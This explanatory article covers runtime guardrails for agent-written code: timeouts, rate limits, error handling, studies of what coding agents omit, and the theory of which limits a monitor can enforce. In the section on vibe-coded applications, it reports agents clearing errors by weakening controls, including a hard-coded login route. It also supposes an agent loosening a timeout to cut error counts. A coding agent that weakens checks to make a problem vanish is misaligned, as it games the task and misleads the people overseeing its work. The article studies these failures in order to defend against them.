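# Runtime Guardrails for AI-Generated Code: Enforcing Error Handling, Rate Limits and Timeouts

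## The difference between intending a limit and enforcing one

A runtime guardrail is a limit on what a program may do or consume that the surrounding system enforces while the program runs. Most guardrails on ordinary business software deal with mundane failures, such as a request that never gets an answer, a loop that sends the same message ten thousand times, or an error that the code catches and then ignores. Programmers have long handled these failures with limits in their own code. Relying on those limits has become harder because coding agents, AI models that write, run and change code with little step-by-step direction, now produce a lot of new software, and the people who deploy it may have only a general understanding of it.

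An intended limit is written in a prompt, a comment or the code, but the program can run without applying it. An enforced limit applies to every relevant operation at run time, whatever the program's author wrote. The difference is hard to see by reading the code, since a program can contain a correct time limit that never takes effect.

### The basic mechanisms

A server is a program that waits for requests from other programs and answers them. An online shop usually relies on several servers, and requests between them cross a network, where they can fail or stall.

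Error handling is the part of a program that decides what happens after an operation fails, such as whether to show the customer a message or undo a half-finished order. A timeout is the longest time a caller waits for one operation before treating it as failed. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that a waiting caller holds on to memory, connections and other scarce resources, and that enough waiting callers can exhaust them.

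A retry repeats a failed operation, and it often works because many failures are brief. A rate limit caps the number of operations in a period of time, and the service receiving them usually sets it. *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, from the payments company Stripe, describes the company's most important limiter as one that holds each user to a fixed number of requests per second. That limiter had rejected millions of requests in a single month, often because a customer's test script had run out of control. A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service for a while after repeated failures, then tests the service with a few calls. This reduces traffic to a struggling service and saves callers a pointless wait.

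### A checkout service

Suppose a coding agent writes a shop's checkout service. The service takes 30 purchases a second and has 100 worker slots. Each slot handles one purchase at a time, and a purchase keeps its slot while it waits for something. When all 100 are busy, the next customer has to queue or gets an error page. Each purchase makes one call to a payment provider, the outside company that charges the card. The provider normally answers in 0.2 seconds and accepts at most 50 calls in any second.

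These figures are close to real ones. Stripe's developer page *Rate limits* lists a default cap of 100 requests a second for a live account, 25 a second for most single operations and 50 requests in progress at once. Calls above a cap get a 429 error, "Too Many Requests". A real shop with 30 purchases a second would exceed the default for a single operation and would have to request an increase, and Stripe asks for at least six weeks' notice of a large one.

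On an ordinary day the service is nearly idle. If we ignore the small amount of other work in a purchase, the average number of busy slots is the arrival rate times how long each purchase holds its slot, or 30 per second × 0.2 seconds = 6.

Now the provider hangs, accepting calls but never answering them. This is worse than a crash, because a call to a crashed service usually fails at once and the caller can move on. Purchases arrive at 30 per second and none finishes, so the 100 slots fill in about 3.3 seconds. After that the shop can sell nothing. If the same slots also serve the basket and the order history, those fail too, although neither needs the provider. Even after the provider recovers, calls it lost while hanging may never get an answer and can hold their slots until somebody restarts the shop's service.

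With a one-second timeout, each purchase holds its slot for at most one second, so 30 slots are busy and 70 stay free. Customers still cannot pay, but they find out within a second, and sales resume as soon as the provider recovers.

### One rule in four forms

The shop wants the rule "do not wait more than one second for the provider". The easiest way to express it is a sentence in the prompt, the instructions that the agent works from. The agent may well follow it, but the sentence affects the agent only while it writes the code. The finished program enforces the limit only if the agent coded it everywhere it was needed. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, makes the same point about agents running in production, saying that prompt instructions influence a model's behaviour "without enforcing anything".

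The rule can also exist as a function that nothing calls:

```python
def charge_with_timeout(card, amount):
    return provider.charge(card, amount, timeout=1.0)

def checkout(order):
    provider.charge(order.card, order.total)
    order.mark_paid()
```

The function `charge_with_timeout` is correct and would pass its own tests, but `checkout`, which runs on every purchase, calls the provider directly with no time limit. Anyone who searches the code for "timeout" will find one and may well conclude that the rule has been met. When the provider hangs, the slots fill in 3.3 seconds, just as they would if `charge_with_timeout` didn't exist.

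Suppose somebody notices and makes `checkout` use the function. The charge now has a wrapper, a layer of code around the call that adds the time limit. A month later the agent is asked to add a fraud check on large orders, which are one purchase in ten. The check calls the provider before the charge, and the agent writes that call without the wrapper. When the provider hangs, 27 purchases a second time out after one second and together occupy 27 slots. The other three per second hold their slots indefinitely and fill the remaining 73 in about 24 seconds. Wrapping one call has only postponed the outage, and it has made the cause harder to find because the charge itself still times out correctly.

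This kind of gap is older than coding agents. *How to Patch Requests to Have a Default Timeout* (2022) describes an example. Requests, a popular Python library for calling web services, has no default timeout, so a call can hang forever unless its author remembers to set one. At a client company, ev.energy, outages at remote servers made background tasks take 45 minutes instead of 4.5 seconds. An audit of the code to add the missing timeouts "only got so far", because new code, some of it from third parties, kept arriving without them. Changing the library itself worked, because every call without a timeout then got one.

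The remaining form is a setting outside the program. The shop's operators put a proxy, a separate program that relays network traffic, between the checkout service and the provider, and they configure the network so that no other route to the provider exists. The proxy ends any call that lasts longer than one second and returns an error. The limit applies even if the agent forgot the rule, and it covers any calls the agent has added since. The proxy is a monitor, a component that can block, stop or replace an operation before or while it happens. The enforcement point is the place where the monitor sits, in this case the network path.

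| Form of the rule | Busy slots 10 seconds after the provider hangs | All 100 slots busy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | 30 if the agent put the limit everywhere, 100 if it left it out | never, or after 3.3 seconds |
| Function that nothing calls | 100 | after 3.3 seconds |
| Wrapper around the charge, none around the fraud check | 57 | after about 24 seconds |
| Setting in a proxy that every call must pass | 30 | never |

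The last row assumes that the program abandons a purchase when the proxy returns an error. A program that retried endlessly after each error would keep holding its slots, however strict the proxy was. The proxy also has no way to detect whether the provider charged the card before the call ended, so a timeout limits the wait but leaves the outcome of the payment unknown. This is one reason why error handling is also necessary.

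### Three tests of enforcement

Computer security has had a precise account of the difference between the proxy and the wrapper since the era of shared mainframes. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the program must never be able to run without it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

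Anderson showed how an existing system fell short. On a Honeywell machine of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system counted as part of the checking mechanism, it was far too large to test exhaustively. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and several break-in exercises had succeeded.

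The same requirements carry over to limits on time and volume as three questions. Does every relevant operation pass the monitor? Is the monitor out of reach of the program's author? Can somebody check how it behaves? (Which kinds of rule a monitor can guarantee at all is a separate matter, with a formal theory of its own.)

A prompt has no monitor to evaluate. The wrapper is easy to check, but it misses the fraud call, and the agent can delete it in any later change. The patched library at ev.energy does better because it covers every call through that library, including those in third-party code. Still, it is a very good default rather than an enforced limit. It supplies a timeout only when the caller gives none, so a caller who asks for an hour gets an hour, and it depends on one line at start-up that anyone with access to the code can remove.

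The proxy can pass all three, but only if the network blocks every other route and the agent cannot edit the proxy's configuration. An operator can check the limit by pointing the proxy at a fake provider that never answers and timing the calls. If the shop later lets the agent manage its infrastructure as well as its code, the one-second limit will again be only an intended one, even if nobody changes it.

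Anderson had malicious users in mind, but whether a coding agent can remove a limit matters even if the agent isn't malicious. An agent told to stop checkout errors could reasonably find that a 30-second limit produces fewer of them than a one-second limit.

Enforcing a limit in a proxy is also riskier than setting it in a wrapper, because a wrong value affects every call instead of one. At ev.energy, the developer started with a default timeout of 30 seconds because some outside services were known to be slow, and planned to lower it to five.

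### When the author is an AI agent

The argument so far applies whether a person or an agent wrote the checkout service. However, intended limits have always needed somebody to notice when one was missing, and having an agent write the code changes how far people can rely on those limits.

Reviewers now have more code to check. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers with AI tools produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging), according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The time to review and merge a change rose by 49%, from about 7 days to 10.5, and the amount of finished software did not rise measurably. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the typical engineer at the AI company Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter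 of 2026 as in 2024. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, adds that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

The evidence on whether people read less is mixed. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. The reading is often shallow, though, with 58% saying they understood the intent of a change without every detail and 11% saying they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked at public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline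 of about 14% by early 2026. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person to look was the developer who had invoked the agent, against a comparable 21.5% for human work, and agents' changes were merged several times faster.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) is less reassuring. Among pull requests with a recorded review, AI agents did all the reviewing for 57.63% of those written by agents and 52.93% of those written by humans, so this is partly a change in reviewing generally. The two studies are hard to reconcile, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse under different but equally defensible ways of counting. The safer conclusion is that people still look at most changes, but fewer people follow each line, as they must to notice a call without its wrapper.

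An agent also tends to lack the information it needs to recognise that a limit is necessary. This is the central point of Vercel's *Agent responsibly*, a March 2026 post based on an internal talk. An agent does not know the traffic patterns, failure modes or unwritten constraints of the systems its code will share, and one of the post's examples is retry logic that looks correct but floods the service it calls. In the checkout service, nothing in the code records that 30 purchases arrive each second or that the provider accepts 50 calls a second. If the agent adds one immediate retry for each failed charge, a period of failures at the provider can turn 30 calls a second into 60, and the provider then starts rejecting calls that would otherwise have succeeded.

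A team can give the agent the numbers it lacks by putting them in the prompt or connecting it to the team's monitoring, and Vercel advertises "An agent that knows your stack". This would probably prevent the retry mistake. It would not cover next December's traffic, though, and the numbers would still affect the program only as far as the agent acted on them.

Careless code often used to look careless, so its appearance was some guide as well. Vercel's post describes agent-written changes that arrive with a polished description, follow the project's conventions and include reasonable tests, and it concludes that "Green CI is no longer proof of safety" (CI, continuous integration, is the automatic testing of each change). For example, a test of `checkout` will normally use a stand-in for the provider that answers instantly, so a program with no timeout behaves the same as one with a good timeout.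 Testing in the provider's own practice environment may not reveal the difference either. Stripe simulates the card network there, so response times differ from live ones, and it advises customers who test under heavy load to build their own stand-ins with realistic delays.

Vercel proposes moving the rigour from the reviewer into the infrastructure. New versions go first to a small fraction of traffic, and the system withdraws them automatically if things get worse. Load tests and deliberate failures run continuously. The company also turns operating advice into "executable guardrails", such as a `safe-rollout` tool that sets up a gradual release and the conditions for undoing it. Vercel sells hosting, so it benefits when customers rely on their infrastructure for safety. The post gives examples but doesn't measure how often agent-written code fails. Its reasoning still holds up in a case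 like the checkout service, but its remedies differ in kind. Automatic withdrawal applies to every change that goes through the release system, so it can be an enforced limit. A `safe-rollout` tool protects only the changes for which an agent runs it. Vercel writes that agents follow such guardrails autonomously, and perhaps they nearly always do, but the tool is still an intended limit unless the release system refuses changes that skipped it.

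## What AI-written code leaves out

Several companies and university groups have counted what coding agents leave out unless told to include it. Most were looking for security flaws, so the limit they checked most often was a rate limit on login attempts, which keeps attackers from guessing passwords rapidly. They also studied error handling in some detail, but missing timeouts have received much less attention.

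A missing rate limit on incoming requests can also make a shop lose sales. A thief with a list of stolen card numbers can test which ones still work by making small purchases. Suppose the thief's script sends the checkout service 40 purchases a second on top of the usual 30. The service passes all 70 to the payment provider, which accepts only 50 a second and rejects the other 20. If the rejections fall evenly, eight or nine of the 30 genuine customers each second cannot pay, although every part of the shop is working. A cap on purchases per visitor would stop most of the script's purchases before they reached the provider.

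### Limits that nobody requested

The most direct test is *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (2026), by Ong and Vikati of the research group Amplifying. They gave the same six prompts to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4. The prompts asked for a login system, file uploads, search, administrator controls, webhooks (automatic messages from other services) and production settings. Ong and Vikati deliberately left out any mention of security defaults. Each agent built the application three times in each of two web frameworks, FastAPI for Python and Next.js for TypeScript, for 12 sessions in total. Ong and Vikati then attacked the running applications with 33 tests. Neither agent had added a rate limit to any endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests) in any session. Twenty rapid failed logins triggered no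 slowdown, lockout or 429 error.

Agents may sometimes add rate limits, even though none did in these 12 sessions. If they added one in 22% of sessions, 12 sessions in a row without one would still happen about one time in 20. The sessions also weren't fully independent, because each agent's three FastAPI repeats gave identical test results.

The security company Tenzai got a similar result from more agents, which SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* names as Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. Each built the same three web applications from identical prompts. According to the abstract of a talk on the work at AppSec Day Israel (2026), the researchers scanned the code of the 15 applications with standard analysis tools, set AI agents to attack them, and had people verify every finding. They reported 70 vulnerabilities (SecurityWeek gives 69). Login rate limiting was "nowhere to be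 found", and in almost all cases the coding agents had not attempted such controls.

The same 15 applications contained no exploitable SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. According to Tenzai, agents do well when a library has a well-defined protection built in, as is the case for SQL injection. They did much worse when the right limit depended on the business. Four of the five agents let customers place negative orders when the prompt did not say that an order had to be positive.

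Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a larger study, found a broader form of the same weakness. Xint used its own tool to scan 28 applications. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had written 27 of them from scratch, and the other was an AI rewrite of an established PHP message board. After removing duplicates and invalid findings, Xint counted 434 flaws. The largest class, with 93 flaws (21%), was resource exhaustion, in which requests can use up a server's capacity. It accounted for 71 of the 196 flaws (36%) in the 27 new applications and 22 of the 238 (9%) in the rewritten one.

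Xint groups missing rate limits with database queries that return unlimited results and slow operations that block all other work, so it gives no separate count of missing rate limits. All three problems come from a missing limit. The blocking operations are similar to the timeout problem, because a server that does slow work in its only thread, like a checkout service with a single worker slot, can't handle other requests until that work finishes.

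Xint hypothesizes that models leave out such limits because prompts and the example code they learned from rarely include a requirement like "Don't let this be called a million times", and because an endpoint without the limit works when somebody tries it out. The severity of these flaws is less clear. Xint writes in one place that it proved the findings exploitable and in another that it did not run them as live exploits. It also advises reading its count of high-severity exhaustion flaws as an upper bound, since an attacker often has to fill the application with data first.

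### Limits that the program never applies

Agents sometimes do write the limit. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports an experiment by DryRun Security, which sells code security scanning. DryRun had Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT 5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro add features to two projects, a web application for tracking children's allergies and a multiplayer browser racing game. The agents submitted 30 pull requests, and their prompts contained no security guidance. DryRun's scanner checked each pull request, and each whole codebase before and after the work.

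The scanner found 143 issues over 38 scans, and 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one. The six finished codebases contained 53 issues, and the web application had nine before the agents began, so 143 overstates what a team would have shipped.

According to Help Net Security, the agents defined rate-limiting middleware in every codebase but never connected it to the application. Middleware is code that a web framework runs on each request before the rest of the program handles it, and it does nothing until another line of code attaches it. The uncalled function in the checkout example is the same error, and here it appeared in code that agents wrote for realistic projects.

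Accounts of this result differ on whether login endpoints had rate limits. grith's *87% of AI-Generated Pull Requests Ship Security Vulnerabilities*, from a company developing a security proxy for coding agents, has a table in which no agent put a rate limit on its login endpoints, but later says that login routes got rate limiting and password-reset routes did not. TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), which follows DryRun's own announcement, lists a "lack of application-level brute force protections" among the weaknesses in every final codebase. That agrees with Help Net Security and with grith's table, so grith's sentence about protected login routes is probably a loose illustration of patchy coverage. Either way, at least one sensitive endpoint had no working limit. The evidence is weaker than Amplifying's because DryRun analysed the code, while Ong and Vikati sent the 20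 logins and observed the results.

DryRun found the same gap in login checks. In every final version of the game, the agent had written a correct login check for ordinary requests but had not applied it to the WebSocket, the persistent two-way connection that multiplayer games use.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, measured how common this kind of partial protection is in software that people use. In vibe coding, a user describes what an application should do and leaves nearly all the code to an agent. The researchers collected 9,041 vibe-coded applications from GitHub, each with at least 90% of its commits (saved changes) and 90% of its lines written by AI. They then randomly sampled 200 of the 984 that were live web applications. AI auditors searched the sample for flaws, and a flaw counted only if two of the authors agreed it was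 exploitable. This process found 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the sampled applications.

The flaws' histories showed that in 110 cases, or 9.3%, the agent had applied a protection in one place and not in others. In one application, it added an access-key check to a new group of endpoints but left 11 older ones open. In other cases, new code skipped a protection used everywhere else, as happened with the shop's fraud check.

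Another 100 flaws appeared when an agent got rid of a visible error by weakening a control. One agent got past an authentication error by adding a login route with a fixed username and password. These were security controls, but an agent could weaken the shop's timeout for the same reason. A further 50 flaws came from temporary code that nobody finished. In one live application, the login route let people in without verifying their passwords, and a comment in the code said to add the check later.

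### Error handling that no test runs

Code for handling errors has a particular weakness, which is that it runs only when something goes wrong. The checkout service might handle a payment timeout like this:

```python
def checkout(order):
    try:
        charge_with_timeout(order.card, order.total)
        order.mark_paid()
    except TimeoutError:
        order.mark_unknown()
```

The `try` block contains the work that may fail, and the `except` block, which Java calls `catch`, contains the response to a failure. A test with the usual instant stand-in for the provider never runs the last line, so if that line misspelled the function's name, the shop would find out only when a real payment timed out.

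Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how much of the code that agents add is run by tests. They started with 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 4,350 in Python and 532 in Java, and kept those that had been merged and whose code they could build. This left 1,664 in Python and 213 in Java. For each, they ran the project's whole test suite and recorded which of the agent's new lines ran at least once. In Python, tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 lines that agents had added in try-catch blocks. In Java, tests missed 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. A 95% confidence interval for the Java figure would run from about 73% to 93% if those lines were independent, but lines from the same pull request are not.

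In Python, error handling was only somewhat less tested than other new code, which was itself poorly tested. Tests missed 63.1% of new assignments and 73.6% of new function calls. The gap was much larger in Java, where tests missed just 16.1% of assignments. Java statements that raise an error, a larger sample with 80 lines, went untested 67.5% of the time.

Of the pull requests that changed the program itself, 50.4% changed no tests. Among the 605 merged Python pull requests that did change tests, the changes increased coverage of the agent's new lines in only 22.5%. The rest usually added no coverage of those lines because the new tests exercised other code.

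An untested handler may still be correct, and a line counts as tested even if no test checks its result. People neglect error handling too, and the study includes no human pull requests, so it cannot show whether agents neglect it more.

*Our new report* (Loker, 2025), from CodeRabbit, a seller of AI code review, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, against 6.45 in the other group, and gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common. These gaps included missing checks for empty values and incomplete handling of exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program's normal flow.

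Loker could not confirm who wrote each change, so some of the "human" pull requests may have had undetected AI help. Such mislabeling would probably make the two groups look more alike than they are. Differences in size may have the opposite effect, because the comparison counts issues per pull request. If the AI changes were longer, they would tend to contain more issues even at the same rate per line. The direction of the result is plausible, but the factor of two is one company's estimate, based on its own classification of issues.

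Errors that outsiders can exploit are a smaller group. Deng and colleagues found 41 cases of mishandled exceptions, in 16% of the applications they studied. An ordinary mistake, such as a checkout that marks an order as paid after a failed charge, could do a lot of damage without being counted as a security flaw.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) studied the largest sample, 86,726 programs written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. It included only programs that failed to compile or crashed when run, so the sample doesn't show how often AI-written code fails. The programs were solutions to programming-contest problems by older or small models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the study left out programs that ran too long. The paper reports that the code often lacked basic checks on input and memory use, which can lead to resource exhaustion.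 This fits the other findings, but a contest program that runs once on a known kind of input needs few limits, so the result indicates little about a service like the checkout.

### Whether asking helps

If the agents omit limits because nobody asks for them, the simplest remedy is to ask for them. Tenzai tried three versions of this with its original prompts. One added general security instructions, another had an agent work out the security requirements and add them to the prompt before the work started, and the third had the coding agent review its own output. According to the abstract, these solved many of the problems but not all, though it gives no figures.

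Deng and colleagues also tested prompts, newer models and different agent software, and nearly all of them reduced the number of vulnerabilities to some degree. Agent software hardened for security and a prompt demanding production-ready code worked best, but neither eliminated the flaws. According to a figure cited by grith, a simple reminder about security raised the share of Claude's output that was secure from 56% to 66%.

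*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reports worse results from testing 12 combinations of agent software and models on requests to add features to existing projects. One combination, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions 57% of the time and secure ones 11.8% of the time, and adding hints about the likely vulnerability did not fix the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet is older than the Claude models that DryRun and Xint tested, and changing a large codebase is a different task from starting a small one. The results are compatible, but they give little reason to treat a prompt as more than a partial remedy.

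It is also easier to ask for a rate limit than for security in general. Ong and Vikati describe the agents as literal because they usually build what the user asks for, and estimate that adding a rate limit takes about five lines of code. An agent would probably add one if asked, but someone would first have to know it was necessary.

The framework made a larger difference than the choice of agent. Both agents passed 92 to 96% of the main tests on FastAPI and 73 to 75% on Next.js. Next.js leaves more of the protective work to the developer, whereas FastAPI, for example, rejects badly formed requests at every endpoint by default. When Ong and Vikati removed six tests that were structurally easier on FastAPI, the gap fell from 23 points to about 12. Neither framework supplied a rate limit automatically, and no session on either had one. This small experiment suggests that a protection is more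 likely to be present if the environment supplies it than if the agent has to add it.

### How far the evidence reaches

A program without a rate limit may still be safe. In many companies the limit sits in a gateway, a server that receives outside requests before they reach the program. If the shop capped purchases there, the agent's omission would do no harm. Ong and Vikati raise this objection to their own result and ask people to read "0/12" as showing only that the agents did not add a limit inside the application without being asked.

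The objection is weaker for small applications whose makers know little about infrastructure, because someone has to set up the gateway. It is also weaker for the flaws that Deng and colleagues counted, because they checked the live sites as well as the code, where any protection in front of the applications could have taken effect.

| Source | What wrote the code | Human comparison | What the publisher sells |
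|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and Vikati | Claude Code (Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) | none | benchmark studies for makers of software tools |
| SecurityWeek, on Tenzai | Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin | none | AI that finds vulnerabilities |
| Xint | five models, the newest Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | none | the scanner used in the study |
| Help Net Security, on DryRun | Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | the scanner used in the study |
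| Deng and colleagues | Claude Code and Lovable | none | nothing directly; one author works at Microsoft |
| Dipongkor and colleagues | Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, Devin | none | nothing (university research) |
| Loker | AI tools that left traces in the pull request | 150 pull requests, assumed human | AI code review |
| Nogueira and colleagues | seven older or small models | none | nothing (university research) |

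A company that sells scanners benefits when scanners find a lot. This matters more for a total such as 143 issues, which depends on what the scanner treats as an issue, than for the test of 20 failed logins, which anyone can repeat to see whether a 429 comes back. Ong and Vikati also ran four standard code-analysis tools on their 12 applications, and these reported no issues. A team that relied on such tools would have had no warning of the missing rate limit, which appeared only when somebody ran the application and attacked it.

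The lack of a human comparison also limits the conclusions. If human developers given the same six prompts left out the login limit too, the agents would only be producing an ordinary omission faster. That would still be a reason to enforce the limit elsewhere, but it would not support the stronger claim that AI-written code is worse in this respect. The main evidence here for that claim is Loker's comparison.

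The newest models in any of these tests are Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in the Xint study announced on 22 July (Leano, 2026, *Xint Research*). Newer models may well behave differently. Xint credits recent models with writing safe database queries unprompted, although Deng and colleagues found injection flaws of various kinds in 54% of the live applications they examined. Models could likewise start adding rate limits unprompted. However, resource exhaustion was still the largest class of flaw in the applications that Xint's models built from scratch, and the samples for each model are too small to show a trend. Repeating Amplifying's 12 sessions with a current model would be an easy way to check.

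### Outages

None of these studies traces a missing limit to an outage. Loker mentions several prominent incidents and postmortems in 2025 in which people pointed to AI-written changes as a contributing factor, but names none of them. Loker also cites a report that pull requests per author rose 20% in a year while incidents per pull request rose 23.5%. Xint attributes these numbers to the software company Cortex and adds that change failures rose 30%.

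If the two increases apply to the same developers, incidents per author rose by about 48% (1.20 × 1.235 = 1.48) as coding agents spread. But the figures do not separate incidents caused by AI-written changes from the rest, and a company may also have changed its staff, its traffic or the way it records incidents during the year. To attribute an outage to a limit missing from AI-written code, an investigator would need to identify the change that caused the outage, establish that an agent wrote it, and show that the limit would have prevented the failure.

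## Which limits a monitor can guarantee

When a coding agent leaves out a limit, the people who run the program can add one from outside, as the shop did with its proxy. But no monitor can guarantee every limit, even one that checks every operation and can't be tampered with. The proxy can keep calls to the payment provider to at most 50 a second, but it can't ensure that the provider answers any of them within a second. Computer scientists have worked out which limits a monitor can guarantee, and their result also shows what a timeout guarantees.

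### Safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) models an execution as a sequence of events, such as "purchase arrives", "program calls the provider" and "program marks the order as paid". The sequence may be infinite, since a server can run indefinitely. A monitor receives each event just before it happens and either allows it or stops the program. It can record past events, but it has no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

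This lack of information places three restrictions on the rules a monitor can enforce. The monitor must evaluate each execution separately, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on comparing several. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different, and a monitor only observes the run that happened. The monitor also cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later event will repair it, because the program might stop first. Finally, any execution that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of events, because a monitor never reaches the end of an endless execution.

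A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows in some finite beginning of the execution and no continuation can repair it. Formally, let P be the set of executions that obey the rule. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i events of σ, followed by any continuation τ, also form an execution outside P.

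"At most 50 calls in any second" is a safety property because once a 51st call goes out within a second, nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. A monitor that stores the times of the last 50 calls can detect the 51st before it goes out and block it.

A monitor can never establish a violation of "every customer eventually gets an answer", because the answer might still arrive however long the customer has waited. The rule is therefore not a safety property. Schneider made the same point about access to shared resources. "Nobody is denied the resource forever" is not a safety property, but "nobody is denied the resource for more than a set number of seconds" is, because the violation has occurred as soon as the time runs out.

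Schneider also showed how to turn a safety property into a working monitor using a security automaton, a machine with a set of states and a list of the events each state accepts. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that accepts everything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state that accepts everything except sending. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and stops the program at the first event the current state does not accept. Several monitors can run together, and the program then has to obey all their rules, so the shop could add a spending cap without redesigning its rate limit.

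Like Anderson's reference monitor, the model assumes that every relevant event reaches the monitor. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message and that the rule has to cover them all. Some may be as easy to miss as the shop's fraud check.

Another of Schneider's examples, similar to the checkout, is a rule that forbids a seller to do anything except deliver the service once a customer has paid. An automaton can enforce this rule, but the seller can still obey it by stopping altogether. The stronger rule that service always follows payment is not a safety property. Similarly, a monitor could prevent the checkout from cancelling an order after charging the card, but it could not make a crashed checkout mark the order as paid.

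### Events that a monitor cannot block

This kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them, as Schneider pointed out. For example, a maximum wait in seconds is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because no monitor can stop time from passing. A monitor could enforce a limit on the program's own steps by halting the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds this exception into the theory. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which the monitor can detect but not prevent. Clock ticks are only observable. So are failures, since a monitor that could prevent them would have little need for rules about them.

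The first policy forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. If the program attempts a login two ticks after a failure, the monitor blocks it. The monitor keeps blocking logins until the fourth tick, because a failure might happen just before a tick, and three ticks would then span little more than two full units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the policy because only a login can violate it, and the monitor can block logins.

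The second policy requires a delivery within three time units after each request. After a request and three ticks, the policy holds because the delivery could still come. A fourth tick would break the policy, and the monitor cannot block that tick.

If the monitor refuses every request at the start, it also refuses those that the program would have served in time. If it stops the program after the third tick, it may cut off a delivery that was about to arrive, and the customer still gets nothing.

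Both attempts fail transparency, the requirement that a monitor leave every execution that obeys the rule unchanged. Researchers also require soundness, which means that the monitor lets no violation through. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce any rule that an idle program obeys by stopping every program immediately.

Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if three conditions hold. Every violation must happen at an event that the monitor can block. A computer must be able to decide, for any finite sequence of events, whether some continuation would obey the rule. And a program that does nothing must obey the rule. For ordinary limits, the first condition is the one that matters. A quick way to check it is to identify the event that would break the rule and see whether the monitor can block it.

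| Rule for the checkout service | Event that would break it | Can a monitor block that event? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 calls a second go to the provider | the 51st call | yes |
| No calls go to the provider during a circuit breaker's refusal period | a call in that period | yes |
| The provider answers every call within one second | a clock tick | no |
| Every purchase finishes within three seconds | a clock tick | no |
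| Every purchase eventually finishes | none, since the violation is never complete | there is nothing to block |

Rate limits and circuit breakers also depend on the clock, but the passing of time can only make more calls acceptable under them, whereas it brings unfinished work closer to violating a deadline.

Even a rate limit covers only the events at the monitor. The proxy controls when calls leave the shop, not when they reach the provider. If the network delays some calls from one second and they arrive with the next second's, the provider may count more than 50 in a second and reject some, even though the proxy enforced the limit correctly.

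Error handling has the same problem. Basin and colleagues consider a rule that a system must respond to any failure by undoing its earlier steps in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose the checkout reserves an item, charges the card and then fails, so it has to refund the card and release the item. A second failure just after the refund would break the rule, and a monitor cannot block failures. It could still block new work on the order until the clean-up was complete.

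### What a timeout guarantees

Many real monitors can do more than stop a program. When the shop's proxy ends a call, for instance, it returns an error and the checkout carries on. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes one such monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress events that the program attempts and insert events that it never attempted.

The main example is a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. If a customer takes three apples, the automaton holds that event back. If the customer's next action is paying for three apples, the automaton releases both events together. If the customer does something else first, it issues a warning and abandons the transaction. Apples therefore never leave without payment, although no monitor could have forced the customer to pay.

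A later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), proved that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. Because they can hold events back until the sequence is acceptable, they can enforce rules that an execution breaks and then satisfies again. For example, an execution may break a rule while a transaction is half-finished and satisfy it once the transaction is complete. An endless execution obeys the rule if it keeps returning to an acceptable state.

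This only works for events that a monitor can hold back without anyone noticing. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should never have sent it.

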